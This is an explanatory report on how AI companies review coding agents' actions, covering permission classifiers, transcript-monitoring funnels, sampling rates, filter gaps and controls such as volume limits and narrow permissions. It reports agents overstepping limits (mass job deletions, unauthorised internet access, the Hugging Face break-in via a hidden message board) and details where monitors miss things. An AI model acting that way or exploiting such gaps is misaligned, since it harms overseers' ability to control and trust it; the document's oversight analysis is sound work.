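The remaining failures are mostly due to limits on what the classifier could know. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November repeat of the test with newer versions of three agents. The reviewers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. The benchmark counted an action as unauthorised if it broke a rule such as "delete only your own files". For 132 of the 143 unauthorised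 actions, the rules they broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. False alarms also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. Switching to stronger models had brought no such improvement. In 384 complete reruns with the rules stated, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions.

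The 81% therefore mainly measures how auto mode handles vague instructions, a weakness that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentioned at launch. The 17% comes from 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it excludes actions that nobody noticed. A user's actual miss rate probably depends heavily on how precise their requests are.

In the branch deletion example, the programmer knows which branches belong to colleagues, but the classifier has that information only if someone provides it. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

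*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also shows that what a reviewer can see affects how much harm it prevents. On 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% of runs with no approval and 14.8% with auto mode, though Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on a different model from the one Anthropic uses. They then replaced that classifier with a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges the effects. Within Claude Code, this reduced harm to 10.0% of runs.

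### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex uses a sandbox instead of Claude Code's list of permitted actions. Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, examines only requests to go outside the sandbox, such as to use the network or edit files outside the permitted folders. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Auto-review can read what the agent's tools returned.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of those prompted by malicious instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers still found ways to mislead it and that it can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks that attempt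 too and may deny it again.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who see too many routine requests to first adjust the sandbox boundary by adding narrow exceptions for commands they know are safe. It warns that broad exceptions can erase the boundary. Adding an exception because a command has proved safe is a decision about risk. But if users add one only because there are too many requests, review capacity is again deciding which actions get reviewed, and the change won't appear in any review queue because it is made in a settings file.

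Scarce attention can also affect how a company tunes the model. OpenAI accepted that its AI code reviewer would catch somewhat fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass slow or noisy tools. That is probably the right choice for a tool people can ignore, but it means the errors the reviewer reports depend partly on developers' patience.

### Whether this keeps human oversight or replaces it

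AI review replaces human oversight of individual actions, and the companies acknowledge this. Anthropic describes its classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". The dispute is over how much is lost when AI replaces human reviewers, and whether people keep enough control in other ways.

The best argument for AI reviewers is how they compare with actual human reviewers. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and its catch rate did not fall during long sessions. A company can also run more copies of it as volume grows, so the branch deletion can get the same check in a busy week as in a quiet one. No fixed team of people can promise that. But Willison points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through. If that rate stays the same, ten times as many agents will produce ten times as many misses.

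A common objection is that two AI models may make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two reviewers both miss a problem as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If one misses 10% and the other 5%, both miss 0.5% when their errors are independent, and 5% when the better reviewer's errors are all shared. With a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 2.5%, five times as many as under independence.

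Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of about that size among 15 models judging factual claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests, but the rate of shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate reviewer may therefore help more than choosing one from a different company. The paid testers added almost nothing to Anthropic's classifier, even though their errors were almost uncorrelated with the classifier's (a correlation of about 0.09).

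Other research suggests that the problem could be worse than a correlation of 0.3 implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge their own actions too leniently, especially harmful ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. None of these papers measures how often an agent and its reviewer both misjudge a command in real work.

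Shared errors matter when a second reviewer is supposed to stop what the first one allowed, as when a classifier checks an action the agent has already judged acceptable. They do no extra damage when the second reviewer can only clear actions the first one flagged. In that setup, if the first reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions and the second misses 5%, together they catch 85.5% if their errors are independent and 90% if their errors overlap completely, because the second reviewer then clears none of the dangerous actions the first one caught.

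*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against itself. Yang and colleagues' results support this, since a written rule gave the reviewers information that the agent's own commands did not contain. People have to write such rules, but that work doesn't grow with every action.

A company that relies on the filter also needs people to examine some of the actions it allowed, because those include any it should have blocked. They need to repeat this audit after each update. Published error rates are a poor substitute because they go out of date. Anthropic's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Sonnet 5 in the version that Yang and colleagues tested in November.

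People still make some individual decisions. Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Garner Health and at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, don't let the agent message other people without approval. Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. The prototype escalated actions based on what they would do, rather than on a count of blocks as auto mode does.

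The medical system in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) behaves similarly. Its AI reviewers often flagged cases for a clinician when their confidence was high but they rated the case high-risk. This is sensible, because a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and errors do the most harm in high-risk cases.

Companies can write such requirements into fixed rules. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of a project, and where Claude may approve it. Such rules can be stricter where the risk is higher, and they don't loosen when the queue is long. But if agents propose twice as many changes to the protected parts, human reviewers will have twice as many requests to read.

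## How AI companies review their own agents after the fact

The classifiers described above check an action before it runs. AI companies also record what their own agents do and later search the records for signs that an agent broke a rule, hid something or damaged the company's systems. Mistakes can spread to the next models, because these agents help build and test them. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

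To review its agents after the fact, an AI company logs their activity as transcripts. A model called a monitor reads some of the transcripts and flags any that look suspicious. Other software filters the flags, and people read a few of the transcripts that remain. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies known to have published information about this kind of monitoring.

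| Stage | OpenAI, five months to March 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent activity | Tens of millions of coding runs | – | 50–100 million transcripts a week on its main internal platform |
| Read by a monitor | 99.9% of coding traffic | At least 10% of edits and commands, for over 90% of staff | From 0.02% to all of it, depending on the type of traffic |
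| Flagged | About 1,000 moderate alerts | About 10,000 a week | About 100,000 a week |
| Reaching a person | About 1,000, or 46 a week | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |

### OpenAI's alerts

By March 2026, one of OpenAI's most capable models was reading nearly all of the internal coding work done by the company's agents, including their reasoning. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour to test the system, so fewer than 46 a week were genuine. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of runs reached a person.

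OpenAI says it sends the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes, but stopping the agent can take much longer. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, the monitor flagged a run within 15 minutes and a person opened the case three minutes later. The run then continued for two and a half hours before anyone ended it. Nearly all of the delay came after the review began, so a shorter queue would have saved at most three minutes.

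### Anthropic's sampling and filters

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in February a monitor examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. It also read what the agent had done earlier in each run, so it covered more than 10% of all actions. The monitor raised 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

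By April, Anthropic was sampling different kinds of traffic at different rates. One monitor, which read both what an agent received and what it produced, examined 25% of the exchanges in which common coding agents took an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and an extra 0.02% of all traffic. A second monitor read only the agents' output, including all the reasoning from the common coding agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's later report, gives the same rates for the summer.

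These rates apply to single exchanges, and a run contains many. If a monitor samples each exchange with probability *s*, it reads at least one of a run's *n* exchanges with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If exchanges are sampled independently, the chance that at least one exchange in a run of ten is read is 94% at the 25% rate and 2% at the 0.2% rate. A reviewer who reads only an early exchange will still miss any harm that happens later in the run.

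In April the filter discarded 95% of the flags from the fuller monitor. Software summarised the rest and sent a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Across both monitors, people read about 50 transcripts a week. The filter also discarded the monitor's flags on two real incidents in which a model had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this happened because the filter focuses on signs of catastrophic risk, and says it would like to catch such cases too.

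By August the monitors were flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people still read about 50. Anthropic says the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues infer a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People therefore read at most about one in a million. This counts only dedicated safety review. Employees also see what their own agents produce and often read the code, and the security team may notice damage in other ways.

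### Activity that no monitor read

The funnel can't catch anything the company never logged. The security blogger describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of these agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this.

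Sampling only a little traffic can have nearly the same effect as logging none. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all reportedly occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Evaluations, the tests a company runs on its models, were a particular gap. Anthropic monitored some of the riskiest ones as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

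In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which its models might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but no others as severe.

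At 50 a week, people would need about 3,500 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts. Software could search them quickly because Anthropic knew what to look for, and web addresses are easy to find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that Anthropic noticed the unintended internet access only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Extra reviewers at the end of the funnel would probably not have noticed the access sooner, because few of these transcripts entered the funnel.

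### Whether risk or capacity sets the cut-off

Reviewer capacity seems to determine how many transcripts people read at the last stage of Anthropic's funnel. Between February and August, weekly flags rose about tenfold while the number of transcripts people read rose from 20 to 50, so the share of flags they read fell from one in 500 to one in 2,000. Wider monitoring explains some of the extra flags, so they don't show that the agents were behaving worse. But if risk set the threshold for human review, people would have read more transcripts as the monitors found more that looked suspicious. People read about 50 in both April and August, even though the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

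The design of the funnel also suggests that review capacity limits how many transcripts people read. If the filter still discarded 95% of flags in August, about 5,000 a week would have remained, a hundred times the 50 that people read. Software ranks these by how concerning they are, and researchers read as far down the ranking as they have time for. If a transcript takes an hour to read, reading 50 a week is little more than one full-time job. Anthropic could pay for more review, though the work needs specialists who are harder to hire than the salary suggests.

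It may also be that the fifty-first transcript is rarely worth reading. Anthropic could find out by having researchers read a sample of the transcripts that the filter dropped. This is below-threshold testing, the check that U.S. Bank abandoned. Anthropic has done something similar for the monitors it uses in training. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, including a substantial minority chosen without using the monitors' scores, and found that the monitors had missed few important cases.

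It is harder to tell whether risk or review capacity determines OpenAI's threshold. People received the moderate alerts, which suggests that the behaviour's seriousness decided what they saw. But a company can also define "moderate" to yield about as many cases as its staff can handle. A single five-month total doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep the same definition if alerts doubled.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a composite AI lab whose software flags tens of cases a week and whose reviewers can also read tens a week. It is unclear whether the lab tuned the software to suit its staff or hired enough staff for the cases it expected.

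Companies can reasonably defend reading so few transcripts. Review after the fact can't prevent the action, so much of its value lies in discovering bad habits that the company can then correct everywhere. Anthropic argues that a model inclined to cause serious harm would probably try more than once, which gives the monitors several chances to catch it. If a model acts on each of *n* opportunities independently with probability *p*, the chance that it acts exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is at most about 37% for large *n*. But repetition helps only if the monitoring system doesn't make the same mistake each time, and Anthropic's filter dropped both of the mass deletions.

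Reviewers who read a fixed number of transcripts can also keep finding common behaviours as volume grows. Suppose one flagged transcript in 1,000 shows a new kind of harmful behaviour, and people read 50 randomly chosen flagged transcripts a week. On average, they will find the first example after 20 weeks, whether the monitors raise 10,000 flags a week or 100,000. By then, the behaviour will have occurred 200 times at the lower volume and 2,000 times at the higher one. The same increase in flags cuts the chance that they read any particular flagged transcript, such as the only record of a one-off disaster, from 0.5% to 0.05%. Ranking the flags by danger improves these odds if the monitor can detect the danger.

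AI control researchers study how to use models safely even if the models might be trying to cause harm. They commonly measure safety by assuming that people can audit a fixed share of actions, so their results assume a given review capacity.

Anthropic dealt with another shortage of review differently. Its models learn partly by practising on tasks with a scoring rule, called training environments, and a model can learn to cheat from a flawed one. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

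In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. It imposed the freeze partly because of the backlog and partly because it had found that some training runs were accidentally using the models' private reasoning. Still, a company that set its review threshold by risk would do much the same, holding back new work until review caught up. The freeze did not solve every problem, because reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

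### What outsiders can check

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions an agent might take. In February Anthropic's monitor flagged 91% of 187 subtle attacks and nearly all of 83 others that outside researchers supplied. These results cover only the first automated stage. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the whole process, because Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a person.

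OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Anthropic's April update reports a test of the later filters. Staff planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the filters passed four of them on to the researchers. With so few transcripts, the true rate at which the filters pass on such transcripts could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic ran no such test on the filter for its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many more attacks they drop as a result.

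The share of attacks a company catches is the product of the rates at each stage. If the monitor flags 91% of attacks, the filter keeps 80% of those, and people recognise 80% of the attacks they read, the company catches 58%. The rate for people is a guess, because Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

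GovAI makes five recommendations, and the companies have already published part of what it asks for.

| GovAI's recommendation | What OpenAI and Anthropic have published |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Anthropic's sampling rates, and OpenAI's coverage of internal coding |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review | Anthropic's test with five transcripts |
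| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate | No test of human reviewers, according to Pistillo and colleagues |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | OpenAI's 30 minutes, and Anthropic's statement that people almost always review a transcript within a week |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones | Anthropic's tests include five real transcripts that staff altered by hand |

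The second and third recommendations matter most for review capacity. If a company's agents double their output while its reviewers read the same number of transcripts, the company could still report an unchanged flagging rate. But the share of attacks that a person sees would probably fall, because there would be twice as many flags and no more time to read them.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work and report the share that both monitors and people miss. Other industries already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. Such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

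The report also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action until someone fixes the problem. If that time lengthens during an incident, governments could treat it as a sign that flags are overwhelming the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown how much faster.

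### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In OpenAI's own account, people saw warning signs but did not recognise how serious they were or pass on what they knew, which is a different problem from having too few people to read alerts.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

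On July 5, OpenAI's security team responded to a further incident. The team blocked a known security weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected software store, which happened to clear the message board. The evaluations then resumed. OpenAI says the people leading the response did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant.

Neither the threshold nor the queue kept the June alert from reaching people in time, but those people misjudged it. By July 5, at least two groups inside the company had seen the board, yet the people in charge of the response had not heard about it. Coverage was also a problem, since OpenAI found that safeguards it already used in its public products would have flagged the breach as unsafe.

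A shortage of staff could still have contributed, since overloaded reviewers are more likely to dismiss an alert without investigating it, but nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI's planned remedies include tighter network protections, better alerts, monitoring of agents' reasoning and a centralised process for handling incidents. The centralised process most directly addresses what went wrong on July 5, because it could give the May and June observations to whoever leads the next response.

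Investigating what the agents had done took far more effort than routine review. The evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they planned two days on site but needed six, and that their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits. A company can afford such an investigation after a serious breach, but not for every suspicious transcript its monitors flag each week.

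## Sampling, volume limits and narrower permissions

Anthropic's agents produce tens of millions of transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Whether an organisation can do better, and review every action above a risk-set threshold, depends on four quantities. Agents take *N* actions a day, a share *S* of them score above the threshold, a proper review takes *m* minutes, and the reviewers have *R* minutes a day between them. Review can stay risk-proportional only while

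*N* × *S* × *m* ≤ *R*.

*Flow-by-Flow* applies the same condition to patent offices, courts and journals. In practice, the left side has to stay somewhat below the right, because cases arrive irregularly and a team with no spare capacity builds up a backlog.

In the worked example, ten reviewers have 4,800 minutes a day, or 4.8 minutes per case, which is just enough to keep a threshold of 0.1% at 10,000 actions a day. To keep that threshold at a million actions a day, the organisation has to change the other terms by a combined factor of 100. It could hire five times as many reviewers, halve the time each review takes, and limit what its agents can do so that a tenth as many of their actions are risky. Better automated scoring can also lower *S* by removing false alarms.

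If volume keeps growing, reductions like these only postpone overload, as hiring does. If the review load doubles every year, permanently removing 95% of it postpones overload by only 4.3 years. A limit on volume, by contrast, can stop *N* from growing.

### Sampling the actions below the threshold

Even when the condition holds, nobody reviews the actions below the threshold, and the organisation has only the scoring model's estimate of how dangerous they are. U.S. Bank's tests covered cases just under the threshold. Reviewing a random sample of everything below it can also reveal harm in actions that scored close to zero.

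Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen actions and find no harm. If the true rate of harm were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible, which is close to

3/*n*.

With no harm found in 3,000 reviews, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is 0.1%. A team that sets aside 100 reviews a day can reach 3,000 in 30 working days. The bound rises to 0.16% if one of the 3,000 actions proves harmful, and to 0.26% if three do.

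The sample can stay the same size as volume grows, so a fixed team can keep up with it however many agents there are. But a sample of fixed size puts an upper bound only on the rate of harm, not on the total. A rate of 0.1% allows 10 harmful actions a day among 10,000 and 1,000 a day among a million. To show that a million actions a day include no more than 10 harmful ones, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 and find none that were harmful. The whole team of ten would need 300 working days to do that.

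A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the worked example, about 690 of the million daily actions are harmful and run unreviewed, yet a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about one time in eight. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they catch 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, it would be 0.7%, or more than 7,000 harmful actions a day. People miss the most when harmful actions are rare, as they are in a random sample, so the organisation should plant known errors in the sample to measure the catch rate.

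Dividing the sample by severity makes it more useful. Suppose 1% of the actions below the threshold, or about 10,000 a day, touch a customer database or another critical system. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of these. If reviewers find no harm in those 30, they can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of critical actions are harmful, which could still mean 950 a day. If they instead draw half the sample from critical actions and find no harm, that upper bound falls to 0.2%, or 20 a day. The upper bound for ordinary actions doubles to 0.2%, which is worthwhile if critical harms are much worse.

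### Slowing or pausing agents

An organisation can also reduce *N*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends that operators slow or pause agents, or add reviewers, once reviewers exceed a maximum load. This maximum is set for each reviewer, in each risk tier, over a given period. Separate limits for each tier make sense because a reviewer might manage 60 routine cases a day but only 15 difficult ones, and a single total would hide a change in the mix.

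The organisation can work out the load limit by having people judge past cases again with plenty of time, then comparing those judgments with what reviewers caught under normal load. The document presents these controls as options and reports no trial of the load limit, so how well the limit works in a real company is unknown.

Such a limit can be restrictive. If each agent takes 500 actions a day and a tenth of them need review, each creates 50 reviews a day, so a reviewer who completes 100 a day can support two agents. When agents can start other agents, their number can exceed what reviewers can support without anyone deciding that it should. If an agent starts three others, and each of those starts three more, one agent becomes 13. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore also recommends ceilings on how many sub-agents run at once, time limits after which agents shut down,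 and a shutdown signal that passes from an agent to the agents it started.

*Flow-by-Flow* limits reviewers' hours instead of the number of cases. An institution might cap its examiners' combined review time at 100 hours a week, based on its own records of the workload at which errors begin to rise. Unfinished work carries over to the next week. The limit protects the quality of each review but doesn't prevent a backlog. If demand keeps growing at a compound rate, the institution can keep the backlog bounded only by admitting an ever smaller share of cases.

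Submissions that are unusually complex, or that exceed the submitter's allowance, have to take a separate route. To show that such a route is possible, *Flow-by-Flow* describes one in which the submitter waits at an office that checks their identity at the start and the end. The wait might be two hours, multiplied by how far the submission's complexity exceeds the limit. The scheme requires a verified person's time instead of money because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people. Waiting would deter people who send thousands of low-value submissions, but hardly anyone with a valuable one. If a submission is worth $10,000, waiting costs $30 an hour and the multiplier is two, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to outweigh the submission's value. *Flow-by-Flow* does not recommend the scheme as it stands, since it would burden disabled people and people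 far from an office.

In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the full scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. By the tenth year, half of demand still exceeded capacity, compared with 82% if the institution only added capacity. Nobody has tried the scheme, and its advantage mostly disappears if submitters learn to get around the complexity score within about six years.

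The proposal is for institutions that anyone can submit to. A company that runs its own agents controls how many there are, so it doesn't need to make anyone wait in an office. It could give each department an allowance of review hours and charge for any excess. Charging money works better here than at a patent office because the company can spend it on more reviewers, which raises *R*.

However, companies have strong reasons not to slow their agents. AWS warns that reviewing everything the same way slows routine work "to a crawl", and customers who find a company's agents slow can switch to a competitor's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that consumers who run their own agents have no risk department and can approve their own use.

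The pressure is greatest when other people bear the harm. Suppose an agent in the worked example does $500 of work a day and each harm costs $1,000. Reviewing its 50 risky actions takes four hours of staff time, or $200, and prevents about $400 of harm. That is worthwhile for a company that bears all the losses. But if its customers bear nine-tenths of them, the company spends $200 to save itself about $40. Pausing the agent is even less worthwhile, since the company gives up $500 of work to avoid about $50 of its own losses. A volume limit is therefore likely to hold only if someone other than the agents' users can enforce it or the company has to pay for the harm.

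### Fewer risky actions

Making the actions themselves safer reduces the share that need review. Unlike raising the review threshold, it does this without ignoring any risk.

The simplest way to reduce the number of actions that need review is to make actions reversible. If the shared server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, deleting a branch destroys a colleague's work only if nobody notices in time. Suppose the deletion has a 5% chance of removing something a colleague needs, and the colleague would notice within a month 95% of the time. Keeping copies then lowers the chance of lasting loss from 5% to 0.25%. If the threshold for review is set by risk at 1%, the deletion no longer needs a reviewer once the server keeps copies.

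AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify an operator of medium-risk ones as they proceed, and wait for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. The middle tier saves less attention than it seems to, because a notification doesn't help if the operator has 500 others to read. Even with backups, some actions can't be reversed cleanly. A leaked password can't be made secret again, and if other agents have spent two weeks building on a mistaken change, reversing it may break their work.

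Isolation keeps an agent's mistakes inside an environment where they do little damage. In OpenAI's illustration, it meant that 9,280 of every 10,000 actions needed no review. But skipping review is safe only while the isolation holds, and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Some of the review time saved should therefore go to testing the environment's boundary.

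Unlike most limits, spending limits directly bound the total harm. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing an agent system's permissions into a file that separate software enforces. Its example allows a group of agents to spend $1 and run for three minutes. The limit has to cover the whole group, because a thousand agents with $1,000 each can together lose a million dollars. It also has to count earlier spending. In the purchasing example from *SARC*, a person approves any order of €50,000 or more, so an agent could place two orders of €45,000 without review. A daily limit of €50,000 would stop the second.

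Some actions are dangerous enough to ban. *SARC* explains why a penalty, such as a deduction from the score an agent tries to maximise, isn't a substitute. Suppose an action gains *G* when it goes well, but breaks a rule with probability *ε* and then costs a penalty *M*. An agent that maximises its expected score will take the action whenever

(1 − *ε*)*G* > *εM*.

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of a million, the agent goes ahead if the chance of breaking the rule is below about one in 10,000. A million such actions could break the rule almost 100 times. A ban would prevent those violations but give up more than 999,900 actions that would have gone well. This is a good reason to reserve bans for cases where the harm is severe or the agent has a safer way to do the same work.

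How well a ban works depends on where the organisation puts it. *SARC* rates an instruction in the agent's prompt as the weakest option, since the agent may ignore it, and a control outside the agent's software, such as a server that refuses the request, as the strongest. In a simulated purchasing task, this design let no banned action through as long as its rules recognised every violation, but violations got through once the simulation added errors to the rules or their enforcement.

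Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a small prototype on three tasks. In 75 runs, they showed every agent all the tools in the system, including ones it had no permission to use. The agents proposed 187 forbidden actions, and the software executed none of them. The number of attempts is more informative than the lack of executions, because a fixed rule that checks a list of permissions should stop every forbidden call. Luo and Leon-Garcia say the runs are not a security evaluation. The permission limits still left many actions to review. In the supply-chain task, an average run had 32 tool calls and stopped about nine times for human approval, which a script granted automatically.

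Narrow permissions can fail when agents work together. An agent that isn't allowed to delete files can ask one that is, and the second agent may treat the request as an order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each agent less authority than the agent that delegated the task to it, and rechecking that authority at every privileged action. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky in combination. For example, an agent that reads a customer database and then sends an email could be leaking data.

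The main drawback of narrow permissions is that they make agents less useful, because the agents can't solve problems as flexibly. The Gradient Institute spoke to insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that companies mostly confine customer-facing agents to narrow, high-volume jobs such as extracting information from documents. People who find a limit annoying will probably ask for exceptions, which can accumulate until the limit no longer restricts much. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, agents can't widen their own limits, and a change requires separate authorisation.

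### Approving a plan instead of each step

Reviewers can cover more work if they approve an agent's whole plan at once. Suppose a task has 12 steps that would each need a 4.8-minute review, or about 58 minutes in total. If a careful reading of the plan takes 15 minutes, the same team can cover almost four times as many tasks.

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people engage with plans. But a plan leaves out details, and those details may include the danger. A plan to "remove branches that nobody has used for six months" sounds sensible, but it doesn't show that one of them holds a colleague's unfinished work.

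Whether it is worth reviewing plans instead of individual steps depends on the organisation's standard. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of harmful steps when they read every step and 40% when they read only the plan. A team with time to read every step in a quarter of its tasks would catch about 20% of all harmful steps, so reading every plan instead would double the number it catches. But an organisation that had promised to catch 80% of harmful steps above its threshold would break that promise with either method, and would need more reviewers or fewer tasks.

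Software can recover some of the lost detail by treating the approved plan as a limit. If the reviewer approves the deletion of six named branches on the programmer's own machine, the agent can delete those six without asking again, but any other deletion goes back to a person. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design includes a check for an earlier approval that covers the proposed action. This only works if the plan names its targets. The approval can also go out of date, for example if a colleague adds work to one of the six branches an hour later. Steps that can't be undone should therefore still be reviewed individually.

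### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside that list. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives an agent that sifts CVs as an example of a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification.

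The oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. That amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

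Under Article 14, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain serious risks.

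*SARC* argues that oversight is effective only if a reviewer is available when a case arrives, so a queue cannot meet Article 14 if it is overloaded or if reviewers typically reach cases too late to undo the action. *SARC* also says that it does not certify legal compliance and that lawyers disagree about how to turn the Act's wording into working rules.

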